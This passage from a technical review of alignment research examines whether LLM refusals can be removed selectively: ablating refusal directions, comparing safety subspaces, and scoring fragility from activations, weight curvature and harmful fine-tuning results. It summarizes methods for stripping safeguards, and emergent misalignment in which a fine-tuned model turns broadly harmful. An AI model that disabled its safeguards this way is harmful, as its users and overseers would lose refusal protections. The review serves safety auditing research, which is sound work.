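The same Llama 2 model thus shows the bad outcome from both predictions, since an attacker can remove its refusals with little loss of capability and ordinary fine-tuning also damages them. The arrows in the illustration can't represent this because they allow only one direction for safety. If refusal needs several parts of the network to work together, an attacker has to break only one, while a defender has to keep them all working and block every new route around them. Showing that an attacker can isolate a safeguard is therefore only weak evidence that a fine-tuner can avoid damaging it.

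Later research supports the idea that safety training works through few directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) examined safety gradients, the weight changes that would make refusals more likely, and found that they lie in a small subspace. A single general refusal example gave nearly the same direction as a whole batch. However, the few directions that safety training uses may also matter for capability, since removing the top direction in Llama 2 made accuracy collapse.

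How much capability a model appears to lose when its safeguards are removed also depends on how well someone has searched for the right direction. The earlier finding that removing the refusal direction lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA looks like a sign that safety and capability are entangled. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced this loss by 40 per cent on average by optimising a direction to preserve the model's answers to harmless prompts. In a small Gemma 2 model, accuracy was 55.8 per cent before any removal, 47.8 per cent after removing the difference of averages and 51.4 per cent after removing the optimised direction. Testing one candidate direction therefore gives an auditor only an upper limit on the capability an attacker would have to give up, and a better search may lower that limit.

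Wei and colleagues suggested that the sparsity of safety-critical regions could serve as a measure of brittleness alongside attack-based tests, an early proposal for a geometric score. They studied only two models from one family, so they could not check whether sparser safeguards are easier to remove.

### Comparing weight updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, make the fullest case against separability. They used Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned (post-trained) version's weights to get the alignment update. They then applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components that each act along one direction and ranks them by size. The leading *k* directions form a candidate safety subspace, and a matrix *P* projects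 onto it.

Next they fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems or, separately, on 4,000 harmful exchanges. They split the resulting update Δ in two:

parallel part = *P*Δ

orthogonal part = Δ − *P*Δ

Adding only one part back to the aligned model shows what that part does. They also measured the energy-kept ratio, ‖*P*Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖², where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This ratio extends the squared cosine in the earlier illustration from arrows to matrices. One control used directions picked at random from the alignment update, and the other used directions from a random matrix.

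If the candidate subspace were specific to safety, it should hold more of the harmful update than of the mathematical one. It did not. The energy kept rose in proportion to the number of directions, at the same rate for both updates and for the random controls. The behaviour of the models was different. With half the directions kept, the parallel part had more effect when the directions came from the alignment update than when they came from a random matrix:

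| Model | Maths accuracy, before and after full update | Alignment half | Random half | Harm score, before and after full update | Alignment half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13, 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
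| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61, 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

The harm score runs from 1 to 5. The alignment directions amplified both useful and harmful learning, and Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training along these directions has a large effect. The result also shows that updates of the same size can have different effects, which is a reason to weight directions by how much they influence the output, as methods based on Fisher information do.

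The effects on harm and mathematics were more alike in direction than in size. In Llama 2, the advantage of alignment directions over random ones was 28 per cent of the full rise in harm but 10 per cent of the full gain in mathematics. The advantage was also larger for harm in all three Qwen models, and about equal for the two measures in Llama 3.2. The comparison is rough because harm is rated on a five-point scale, while mathematics is measured by accuracy rounded to two decimals. In the largest Qwen model, a difference of 0.01 in accuracy is 14 per cent of the gain. Still, the figures allow for a partial link between these directions and safety.

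In another experiment, which resembles what a cautious fine-tuner would face, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful exchanges, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and did not reduce harmfulness any faster. The published table for this experiment is labelled as the parallel projection, so its exact figures are open to doubt.

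A safety subspace might also exist somewhere other than the leading alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared pairs of updates directly. For each update, they kept the fewest directions that hold a chosen share of its energy, and computed

mode subspace overlap = ‖*Q*₁ᵀ*Q*₂‖² / min(*k*₁, *k*₂),

where the columns of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the two sets of directions and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their numbers. The overlap is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Two random subspaces of 100 directions in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.02.

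Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite directions, so if they act through a shared safety subspace, their updates should overlap most. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair at any layer of any model. The strongest overlap shown was between the harmful and mathematical updates. A model aligned only by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, showed the same pattern. This is good evidence against a large subspace devoted to safety, but the measure could easily miss a small one. If each subspace has 100 directions, sharing one exactly adds only 0.01 to the score.

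The same applies to their test of activations, in which activations from two datasets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics problems. Two sets of activations can vary along the same directions and still have different means. The refusal direction is a difference between means, so this result does not rule it out.

Alignment training teaches much besides safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues also tuned base models on safe responses alone, which should give a purer safety update. The results were similar. However, this tuning produced weak safeguards, so the test had rather little safety to detect. The tuning lowered Llama 2's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the ordinary chat version.

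### Choosing different axes

Whether safety looks concentrated or spread out also depends on the axes. The arrow (0.6, 0.8) has two non-zero entries, but if the axes are turned so that the first lies along the arrow, its entries become (1, 0), and freezing the first entry protects the whole arrow. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to weight matrices in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They record each layer's inputs on harmful requests paired with refusals, find the directions that account for most of those inputs, and rewrite the weights using those directions as axes. They then freeze the rewritten weights that refusals are most sensitive to and fine-tune the rest on an ordinary task.

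In a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B model, ordinary fine-tuning led to an average attack success rate of 53.8 per cent across plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing safety-relevant weights along the original axes reduced this to 34.0 per cent with a tenth of the weights frozen and 18.4 per cent with half frozen. Freezing a tenth along the new axes reduced it to 14.7 per cent.

The gain was smaller in the official chat version. Freezing important weights along the original axes had already lowered the rate from 20.8 to 9.2 per cent. Using the new axes lowered it to 6.9 per cent, but mathematical accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Freezing only 1 per cent of the weights along the new axes worked about as well, which suggests that much of what needed protection was concentrated in those weights. Kim and colleagues accept that safety and capability are entangled along the original axes, but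 their results show that measuring along one set of axes can overstate the entanglement. The protection requires the fine-tuner's cooperation, because someone who wants to remove refusals would leave every weight free to change.

### A separate direction without a separate function

An angle can also overstate separability. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The study concerns a harmful persona in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rather than refusal, but it is relevant because it measured a geometric separation and then tested whether the separation made a difference.

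Nadaf asked whether an edit could remove the model's disposition to act as a misaligned assistant but keep its ability to portray a bad character on request. Nadaf found a direction for the disposition by comparing the model's activations on identical responses when the system prompt described a misaligned assistant and when it described an aligned one. Comparing quoting a villain with quoting a neutral character gave directions for the ability. Projecting the ability directions out of the disposition direction left residual fractions of 0.988, 0.986 and 0.994 at the three layers tested. The disposition direction was therefore nearly at right angles to the ability directions, close to the cosine of 0.1 in the illustration, so removing it should have affected the ability very little.

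Nadaf then removed the remaining direction from six weight matrices, two in each of the three layers. Nadaf measured each behaviour by a margin, the difference in log-probability between a bad continuation and a harmless one. The margin fell by 0.233 for broad misalignment and by 0.460 for portraying bad characters. The edit's selectivity, the first drop minus the second, was −0.227, with an interval from −0.838 to 0.347. An edit selective for misalignment would have given a clearly positive number. The measurements could detect an edit selective for portraying bad characters, since removing the leading direction for that ability lowered its margin by 0.799 and the misalignment margin by only 0.048.

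These results provide no evidence that selective removal works, but they don't prove that it is impossible. The 195 test items for misalignment came from only 75 prompts, and the 120 for portrayal came from 24 basic items. When Nadaf allowed for this, the interval widened and the test could no longer rule out an effect large enough to matter. The edit was also narrow, so the unedited layers of the 48-layer model could still write along the removed direction. Arditi and colleagues edited every layer to remove refusal, and their edit worked.

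Another of Nadaf's experiments shows that results can transfer poorly from activations to weights. Projecting a persona subspace out of the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. Applying the persona projection to the weight updates instead barely changed the rate, which was 26.6 per cent with the projection and 26.7 per cent without it. A subspace that controls a behaviour in the activations can therefore reveal little about which weight changes produce it.

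### How far the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between Wei and Ponkshe comes from differences in their tests and aims. Both teams found that the directions most important to safety training also matter to general ability. Wei and colleagues then subtracted the shared part and removed what was left, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested the leading directions unchanged. Removing refusals from a finished model, as Wei and colleagues did, requires only one weak point. Ponkshe and colleagues wanted to filter the harm out of a fine-tuning update, which requires a subspace that captures most of the harm and little else. The two results are compatible because Llama 2 can have such a weak point without having such a subspace.

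These experiments could have missed a small linear subspace that isolates safety, so they don't establish that none exists. They also don't establish that safety is a detachable module, because Wei and colleagues measured capability with six multiple-choice tests in two closely related models. The most defensible reading is that refusal depends largely on mechanisms the model also uses for other things, plus a small part that an attacker can disable with a modest loss of capability. The persona result is harder to explain this way. Refusing requests may really differ from having a character, or the edit may have been too narrow and the test too weak.

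An auditor therefore can't rely on the angle between two directions to predict how easily a model's safeguards can be removed. Safety and capability can look separable or entangled in the same model, depending on the axes and the candidate direction, and even a nearly perfect right angle didn't guarantee that safety could be removed selectively. Testing separability directly means editing a copy of the model and measuring both refusals and capability, which is already an attack-based test. A measurement that takes less work could replace that test only if it tracked the attack budget needed to break safeguards across many models. Wei and colleagues studied two models, Ponkshe and colleagues five, and Nadaf one, and none of them compared separability with that budget.

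## Scoring a model from its activations

*SKIN-DEEP*, by Lee and colleagues, proposed a measurement of this kind called the Geometric Fragility Score. It is a single number calculated from the activations of an unmodified model, without any attack or fine-tuning. They interpret a high score as a sign that the model's refusals are fragile.

### How the score works

The calculation needs both the released model and the base model its developer started from. Lee and colleagues gave both models the same 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests from public safety benchmarks and half harmless instructions. They matched the two halves for length, so length could not explain a difference in activations. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the prompt's last token.

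They then looked for a direction that post-training had made prominent. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations vary most, which may have nothing to do with safety. Contrastive principal component analysis looks for a direction with much variance in one set of activations and little in another. For each candidate direction *v*, it computes

variance along *v* in the released model − 100 × variance along *v* in the base model

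and keeps the direction with the highest result. A direction with variances of 50 and 1 gets 50 − 100 = −50, while a direction with variances of 5 and 0.01 gets 5 − 1 = 4. The large penalty therefore favours directions that the base model hardly used. Lee and colleagues chose the factor of 100 from eight candidates, according to how well a classifier could then distinguish harmful from harmless prompts.

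Contrastive analysis does not take into account which prompts are harmful, so the next step measures how well *v* separates the two groups. It uses Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between the groups' average positions along *v* divided by their pooled standard deviation. A *d* of 3 means the averages are three standard deviations apart, with little overlap between the groups.

The last ingredient is the cosine between *v* and the refusal direction at the same layer. For a model with *L* layers, the score is

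Σ (*ℓ* / *L*) × |*d*| × (1 − |cosine|), summed over layers *ℓ* = 1 to *L*.

The first factor gives later layers more weight, and the last one shrinks the contribution of layers where *v* lies close to the refusal direction. Here is the calculation for an imaginary model with three layers:

| Layer | Depth weight | Separation *d* | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
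| 2 | 2/3 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2/3 × 2.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1 × 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.40 |

The score is 3.38. If the cosine at layer 3 were 0.8, that layer would contribute 0.60 and the score would be 1.58, even though the prompts would be just as separable. This example only illustrates the arithmetic. Published scores for 16 models range from 0.16 to 2.33, which seems low for a sum over 28 to 64 layers.

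Lee and colleagues call refusal geometrically fragile when it is associated with a pattern of a few directions that an intervention can disrupt. Strong separation in late layers, along a direction that post-training added, fits that description. The reason for the cosine factor is less clear. Removing the refusal direction is proven to switch off refusals, so one could equally expect a model that relies on it to be more fragile. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that closeness to the refusal direction protects a model.

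### Separation without control

Harmful and harmless prompts were separable in every model Lee and colleagues checked. When they fitted *v* on half of the prompts and measured *d* on the other half, the lowest *d* among 14 models was 1.69. Their four main models had similar values, from 2.71 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 3.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest fragility score of the four, but its *d* was a typical 2.88. Its cosine was more distinctive, averaging 0.33 across layers, compared with 0.26 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.16 for Llama and 0.10 for Mistral. Gemma's favourable score therefore depends heavily on the cosine, the factor with the weakest justification.

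A model can also keep this separation after it stops refusing. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised attack success rates as high as 85.7 per cent. The internal signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it.

A direction matters more if removing it changes the model's behaviour. In Lee and colleagues' tests, removing at least one direction did so in four of the six models. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusals from 86 to 68 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 22 to 6 per cent in SOLAR-10.7B. In Llama, removing the leading ordinary principal component lowered them from 14 to 2 per cent. Mistral-7B-v0.2 responded to the removal of each of the three kinds of direction. It was the only model in which removing the contrastive direction,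 which the score uses, had a clear effect. The score therefore mostly measures separation along directions that Lee and colleagues could not show to control refusal.

### The fine-tuning test

To test whether the score is predictive, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless instructions, then measured how many of 50 harmful requests each model complied with. The table lists the models by score, with compliance in per cent.

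| Model | Score | Before | 5 examples | 10 examples | 25 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4 | 80 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.597 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.469 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4 | 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
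| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 68 |

Gemma had the lowest score, and after 200 examples it was the only model that still refused some requests. Its 68 per cent is an average of three runs, which ranged from 48 to 80 per cent. Llama and Mistral complied with many harmful requests even before the fine-tuning, so the fair comparison is among the five models that were initially safe. With only five models, the one with the lowest score could also have the best outcome by chance.

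The rest of Gemma's results do not suggest that its safeguard is harder to remove. It complied with every request after training on 10, 25, 50, 100 or 150 examples, and refused some requests again only at 200. Lee and colleagues do not explain the recovery, and they tested each smaller training set on Gemma only once.

The result also changes if the outcome is the smallest number of training examples that breaks the safeguard. Tulu, which had the highest score, was the only initially safe model to fail after five examples, as the score would predict. The other four held at five and failed at ten, although their scores ranged from 1.315 to 1.899. The training sizes are too far apart to show any smaller differences between them. Every example was harmless, so the test concerns accidental damage and provides no direct evidence about deliberate attacks.

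Three of the 16 ranked models scored lower than Gemma: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat and Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored only 0.160. Lee and colleagues did not include them in the fine-tuning test. Testing them would have been an informative check, since their scores imply that they should hold up at least as well as Gemma.

### How much the score depends on the procedure

The ranking uses raw prompts, without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a conversation. Adding this formatting changes the activations considerably. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, for example, the peak separation was 2.72 with raw prompts and 6.16 with chat formatting. Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B scored highest with raw prompts but had the weakest peak separation of the eight models that Lee and colleagues tested with chat formatting. They therefore advise comparing scores only when they come from the same procedure.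 They also left the hybrid-reasoning Qwen3 models out of the ranking because those models' activations depend on whether thinking mode is on.

The choice of layer weights also affects the ranking. In the chat-formatted group, rankings with equal weights correlated at 0.69 with the standard ranking, while weights that favoured later layers more strongly gave correlations of 0.86 and 0.88. The sum also grows with the number of layers. The depth weights add up to 16.5 in a 32-layer model and 32.5 in a 64-layer one, so a deeper model can get a higher score even if it represents safety in the same way.

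Only people who have the matching base model can use the method. The developer has it, but an outside auditor can compute the score only if the developer has published the base model. An attacker can then also start from the base model, which makes it less useful to know how durable the refusals are.

Lee and colleagues tested only English prompts and models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and their fine-tuning test used one procedure on a small, varied group of models. They describe the result as an association at the end of training, "not a calibrated forecast across attacks, update sizes, or training recipes".

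### Equal refusals, different histories

The premise behind the score, that activations can reveal differences a refusal test misses, has better support. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) created pairs of models from Qwen1.5 at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received only safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first trained on 1,000 harmful examples and then received the same safety training. Both refused nearly every harmful request in HarmBench, but when the team fine-tuned both on examples from the same harmful set, the model with the harmful history lost its safety faster at all three sizes. This may be partly because it had already trained on that set once.

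Before this last step, Yang and colleagues translated the models' activations into words. At several points in each answer, they listed the 20 vocabulary items that ranked highest for an activation, and a language model counted the items that named a relevant harmful goal or method. For example, "phishing" ranked high for one model's activations while it was refusing a request to deceive someone. The models with a harmful history had higher counts on average, but the largest average gap was only 0.106 items per list of 20.

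An auditor could apply this method without a base model or any record of the training data, but it has not yet predicted anything across unrelated models. Yang and colleagues knew each model's history and compared averages within one model family. The same harmful training could have caused both the higher counts and the faster loss of safety, so the study does not establish that a high count in another model would mean its refusals are fragile.

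### Adding noise to a probe

Probes are often too accurate to distinguish between models, so another approach adds random noise to the activations. Suppose probes on two models both classify every activation correctly, but the activations lie 1 unit from the boundary in the first model and 4 units in the second. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 pushes some activations across the boundary, lowering accuracy to 69 per cent in the first model and 98 per cent in the second.

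*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) defines a layer's critical noise as the lowest tested noise level at which a probe's accuracy drops below 60 per cent. The probes distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones in OLMo-2 1B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Their accuracy reached about 95 per cent within 4,000 training steps and then hardly changed.

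In the most relevant experiment, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early checkpoint on three kinds of text. Probe accuracy ended at 74 or 75 per cent in every case, but average critical noise was 7.38 after fables and fairy tales, 6.94 after a text by Darwin, and 5.63 after repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Part of this difference arose because the same noise disturbs small activations more than large ones. Correcting for activation size removed about two-thirds of the gap, leaving a difference of 0.44 between fables and repeated statements (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.91).

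Activation size had an even larger effect on comparisons between layers. Late layers in the final checkpoint tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones, but only about twice as much after correcting for activation size. Comparisons between different models would need a similar correction. Cohen's *d* avoids this problem because it divides by the standard deviation.

The method needs only labelled prompts and access to the activations. It measures how robustly a model represents a distinction, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether this predicts anything about refusal or tampering. A representation that withstands noise could still become disconnected from refusal, as in the models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned.

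### Predicting harm question by question

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations to predict which questions a model would answer harmfully after narrow fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They studied two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. For each test question, they took the model's activation from before fine-tuning, projected it onto 150 random directions and squared the results. They then used regression to predict from these 150 numbers how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be, on a scale from 0 to 100.

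On questions held out from the regression, the predictions explained 22 to 52 per cent of the variation in harmlessness. The typical error was 16 to 21 points, a moderate improvement on the 24 to 27 points from always guessing the average. None of 200 repetitions with shuffled scores came close to this improvement.

The regression learns from the answers of a model that someone has already fine-tuned, then predicts that same model's answers to other questions, so it does not forecast a model's fragility before tampering. Activations from the pretrained model, which had no safety training, worked about as well as those from the released one, so the regression may be detecting topics that invite harmful answers instead of measuring anything about the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that for this analysis they used only one model family, fine-tuned only with LoRA, and examined one layer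 at a time. Their method might still help an auditor choose questions for an attack-based test.

### Comparing the training data

How long safeguards last may also depend on how closely the later fine-tuning data resembles the safety-training data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* by safety-training their own models. For each fine-tuning task, they ranked 7,774 refusal examples by the cosine similarity between their last-token activations and those of the task's data. They trained one model on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar examples and another on the same number of the least similar, then fine-tuned both on the task. The tasks were two small datasets that damage safeguards, one of them openly harmful, and two ordinary datasets, one for following instructions and one for summarising conversations.

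The published results allow 36 comparisons without an added defence, across five models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 families. The low-similarity version gave fewer unsafe answers than the high-similarity version in 35 of them. The exception was Llama 2 7B with 5,000 refusal examples. After fine-tuning on harmful exchanges, its low-similarity version gave unsafe answers to 69.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 67.0 per cent for the high-similarity version.

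The benefit was modest, however, averaging just under six percentage points. Hsiung and colleagues highlight a gap of 10.3 points for Llama 2 13B after fine-tuning on conversation summaries, with 80.3 per cent unsafe answers in the high-similarity group and 70.0 per cent in the low-similarity group. Some of that gap probably existed before fine-tuning, when this model's high-similarity versions were already about six points less safe on average. Using all 7,774 refusal examples helped more than choosing dissimilar ones. After the same fine-tuning, 53.3 per cent of answers were unsafe.

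Similarity also made little difference to how quickly safeguards failed. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on harmful exchanges, after safety training on 1,000 examples. At the start, about 21 per cent of each version's answers were unsafe. After five steps, the rate was 73 per cent for the high-similarity version and 70 per cent for the low-similarity one.

The comparison takes five to ten minutes on one graphics processor, but it requires both sets of training data. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies offering fine-tuning services use it to choose the safest starting model for a customer's data. They did not test the comparison on finished models from different developers, which differ in much more than their refusal examples. For an open-weight release, the auditor may have the safety data but cannot know what users will train on later. An attacker who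 obtains the safety data can also choose training examples similar to it.

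## Scoring a model from the curvature around its weights

Most tampering changes a model's weights, so a forecast based on the weights might work better than one based on the activations. Several scores measure how quickly refusals fail as the weights move away from their released values. They treat harmfulness, or a related loss, as a function of the weights. For a model with working safeguards, this function is low at the released weights. How far the weights can move before it rises, and how sharply it curves upwards, can differ greatly between directions.

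### The safety basin

An early score of this kind comes from *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Peng and colleagues took chat models with seven or eight billion parameters from four families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) and moved their weights along random directions. They scaled each direction layer by layer, so that a step of α = 0.5 changed a layer's weights by half their overall size. At each step they sent 80 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase. This rate hardly changed close to the released weights, but jumped almost vertically further out. They named the flat region the safety basin. Capability, measured by scores on three subjects from a general knowledge test, peaked at the released weights and declined gradually away from them.

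Their score, VISAGE, averages the safety margin over the random steps:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate at α), for α between −0.5 and 0.5.

Peng and colleagues average the VISAGE score over three random directions, and a higher score means a safer neighbourhood. The formula leaves out any point where the attack success rate reaches 100, so it measures the basin's depth more than its width. If one model refuses everything out to α = 0.4 and another only out to 0.1, and both comply with everything beyond, they would score 80 and 20 with every point counted, but both score 100 with the failed points left out. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in later work, although width seems closer to what an auditor wants to know.

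They tested the forecast on two models. The Llama 2 7B chat model scored 85.32 and Vicuna 7B v1.5 scored 73.26. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2 per cent of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2 per cent. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4 and 96.7 per cent. The score ranked the models correctly, but with only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time. Both models had also already lost their safeguards after ten examples, when their compliance rates differed by four points.

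The score depends heavily on the system prompt as well:

| Model | VISAGE, default prompt | No prompt | Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 85.32 | 80.68 | 85.32 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | none supplied | 81.10 | 90.40 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 74.11 | 20.78 | 85.66 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 73.69 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.62 |

Mistral v0.1 loses 53 points without its prompt. Mistral v0.2 ranks above Vicuna with default prompts but almost nine points below it without any prompt. For an open release, the scores without a prompt are the ones that matter. The table also gives Vicuna a default score four points higher than its score in the fine-tuning test. This discrepancy is a third of the difference between Vicuna and Llama 2 that the test relied on.

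### Random directions and chosen ones

A deeper problem with VISAGE is that it uses random directions, whereas fine-tuning follows the gradient, the direction in which the training examples become more probable fastest. In a space of *n* dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of √(2/(π*n*)). With seven billion weights, this is about 0.00001, so a random direction is practically at right angles to any particular direction an attacker might take. When Peng and colleagues tried to plot a fine-tuning run, random directions did not capture its path, so they used the line between the initial and final weights instead.

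Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of moving a model's weights the same distance in different directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99 per cent confidence that over 90 per cent of random directions leave safety unchanged when the typical change to a weight is 0.01. They also used optimisation to search for the most damaging direction, and in all three models they plotted, the smallest step they tried in that direction destroyed every ability they measured, including refusal. Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's long-context version looked much like a random one. Fine-tuning on the instruction dataset Alpaca gave a narrower basin, and ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly while mathematics,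 coding and general knowledge held up.

The basin's shape in Llama 2 7B is similarly uneven. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, found that the model stays safe over a long distance along the line from its unaligned to its aligned weights, but only over a short one along harmful fine-tuning directions. An average over random directions gives little information about how far the weights can move in a harmful direction before the model becomes unsafe.

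Tolerance of random noise may be a better guide to accidental damage. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small, 127-million-parameter model with noise added to its weights. It tolerated noise better and forgot less during later fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. However, they measured general abilities and did not test refusal.

They also proved a guarantee that covers every fine-tuning direction, including the worst. Let *q* be a model's safety score, from 0 to 1, when random noise of standard deviation σ is added to its weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance *d*, the score of the fine-tuned model under the same noise is at least

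Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) − *d* / σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. For Qwen2.5-7B they use σ = 0.003 and *q* = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once *d* reaches 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. Moving each of seven billion weights by one millionth already gives a distance of 0.08. The guarantee is sound, but it runs out long before any realistic attack does.

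### From Fisher information to a local loss

Fisher information makes it possible to calculate which directions are dangerous instead of sampling them. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the released model gives answer *y* to harmful prompt *x*, and let Δ be a small change to its weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of log *p*(old) − log *p*(new) over answers drawn from the released model. For small Δ,

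log *p*(new) ≈ log *p*(old) + *g* · Δ + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ,

where *g* is the gradient of log *p* (its slope with respect to each weight) and *H* contains the second derivatives. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1 whatever the weights are. It follows that *g* averages to zero and that *H* averages to minus the average of *gg*ᵀ. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ*F*Δ, with *F* = average of *gg*ᵀ.

The matrix *F* is the Fisher information. Because Δᵀ*F*Δ equals the average of (*g* · Δ)², a weight change matters to the extent that it lines up with the gradients. Each eigenvector of *F* is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction.

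Suppose a model has a million weights, ten directions with a curvature of 100, and no curvature elsewhere. A step of length 0.1 along one of those ten directions raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. A random step of the same length raises it on average by ½ × 0.1² × (10 × 100) / 1,000,000 = 0.000005, which is 100,000 times smaller.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds on this formula. It defines the loss of an alignment skill, such as refusal, as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers. This loss equals the KL divergence if the released model already gives ideal answers with exactly the right probabilities. No real model does, but the paper shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that near the released weights the loss is at least the quadratic term minus a small remainder.

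### How fine-tuning can bend towards safety

Unrelated fine-tuning often damages refusal, though it should almost always miss the directions that matter if refusal depends on only a few sharp ones, as Wei and colleagues' pruning experiments suggested. Springer and colleagues explain the damage with the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts. First, curvature for a skill such as refusal must be concentrated in a small subspace, where every direction has a curvature of at least λ. Second, the fine-tuning gradient must start nearly at right angles to that subspace. Third, the gradient must turn towards the subspace as training proceeds, at a rate of at least γ. They call this third part curvature coupling.

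A model with two adjustable quantities is enough to show the mechanism. Let *c* be movement along the new task's direction and *s* movement along a safety-sensitive one, both zero at the start, and let the fine-tuning loss be

*L* = −*c* − *k* × *s* × *c*.

The last term means that moving along *s* helps with the task, but only once *c* has grown. Gradient descent changes each quantity at a rate equal to minus its slope, so *c* grows at the rate 1 + *ks* and *s* at the rate *kc*. At the start, *s* does not move at all, and a check of the first update would find it harmless. After a short time *t*, however, *c* is about *t*, so *s* is growing at the rate *kt* and has reached about ½*kt*². The safety loss is then

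½ λ*s*² = λ*k*²*t*⁴ / 8.

The drift grows with the square of training time and the loss grows with the square of the drift, so the loss grows with the fourth power of time. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If the update had pointed in the sensitive direction from the start, doubling the time would multiply the loss by only four, although the damage would begin sooner. In this example γ is *k*√λ, and in general the loss grows at least in proportion to γ²*t*⁴.

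Fourth-power growth would explain why safeguards seem to hold for a while and then fail suddenly. It would also undermine defences that project the safety-sensitive part out of an update only once, at the start. An experiment by Guo and colleagues lends this some support. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose initial gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The attack success rate still rose to between 53 and 55 per cent, compared with 63 to 83 per cent for randomly chosen examples.

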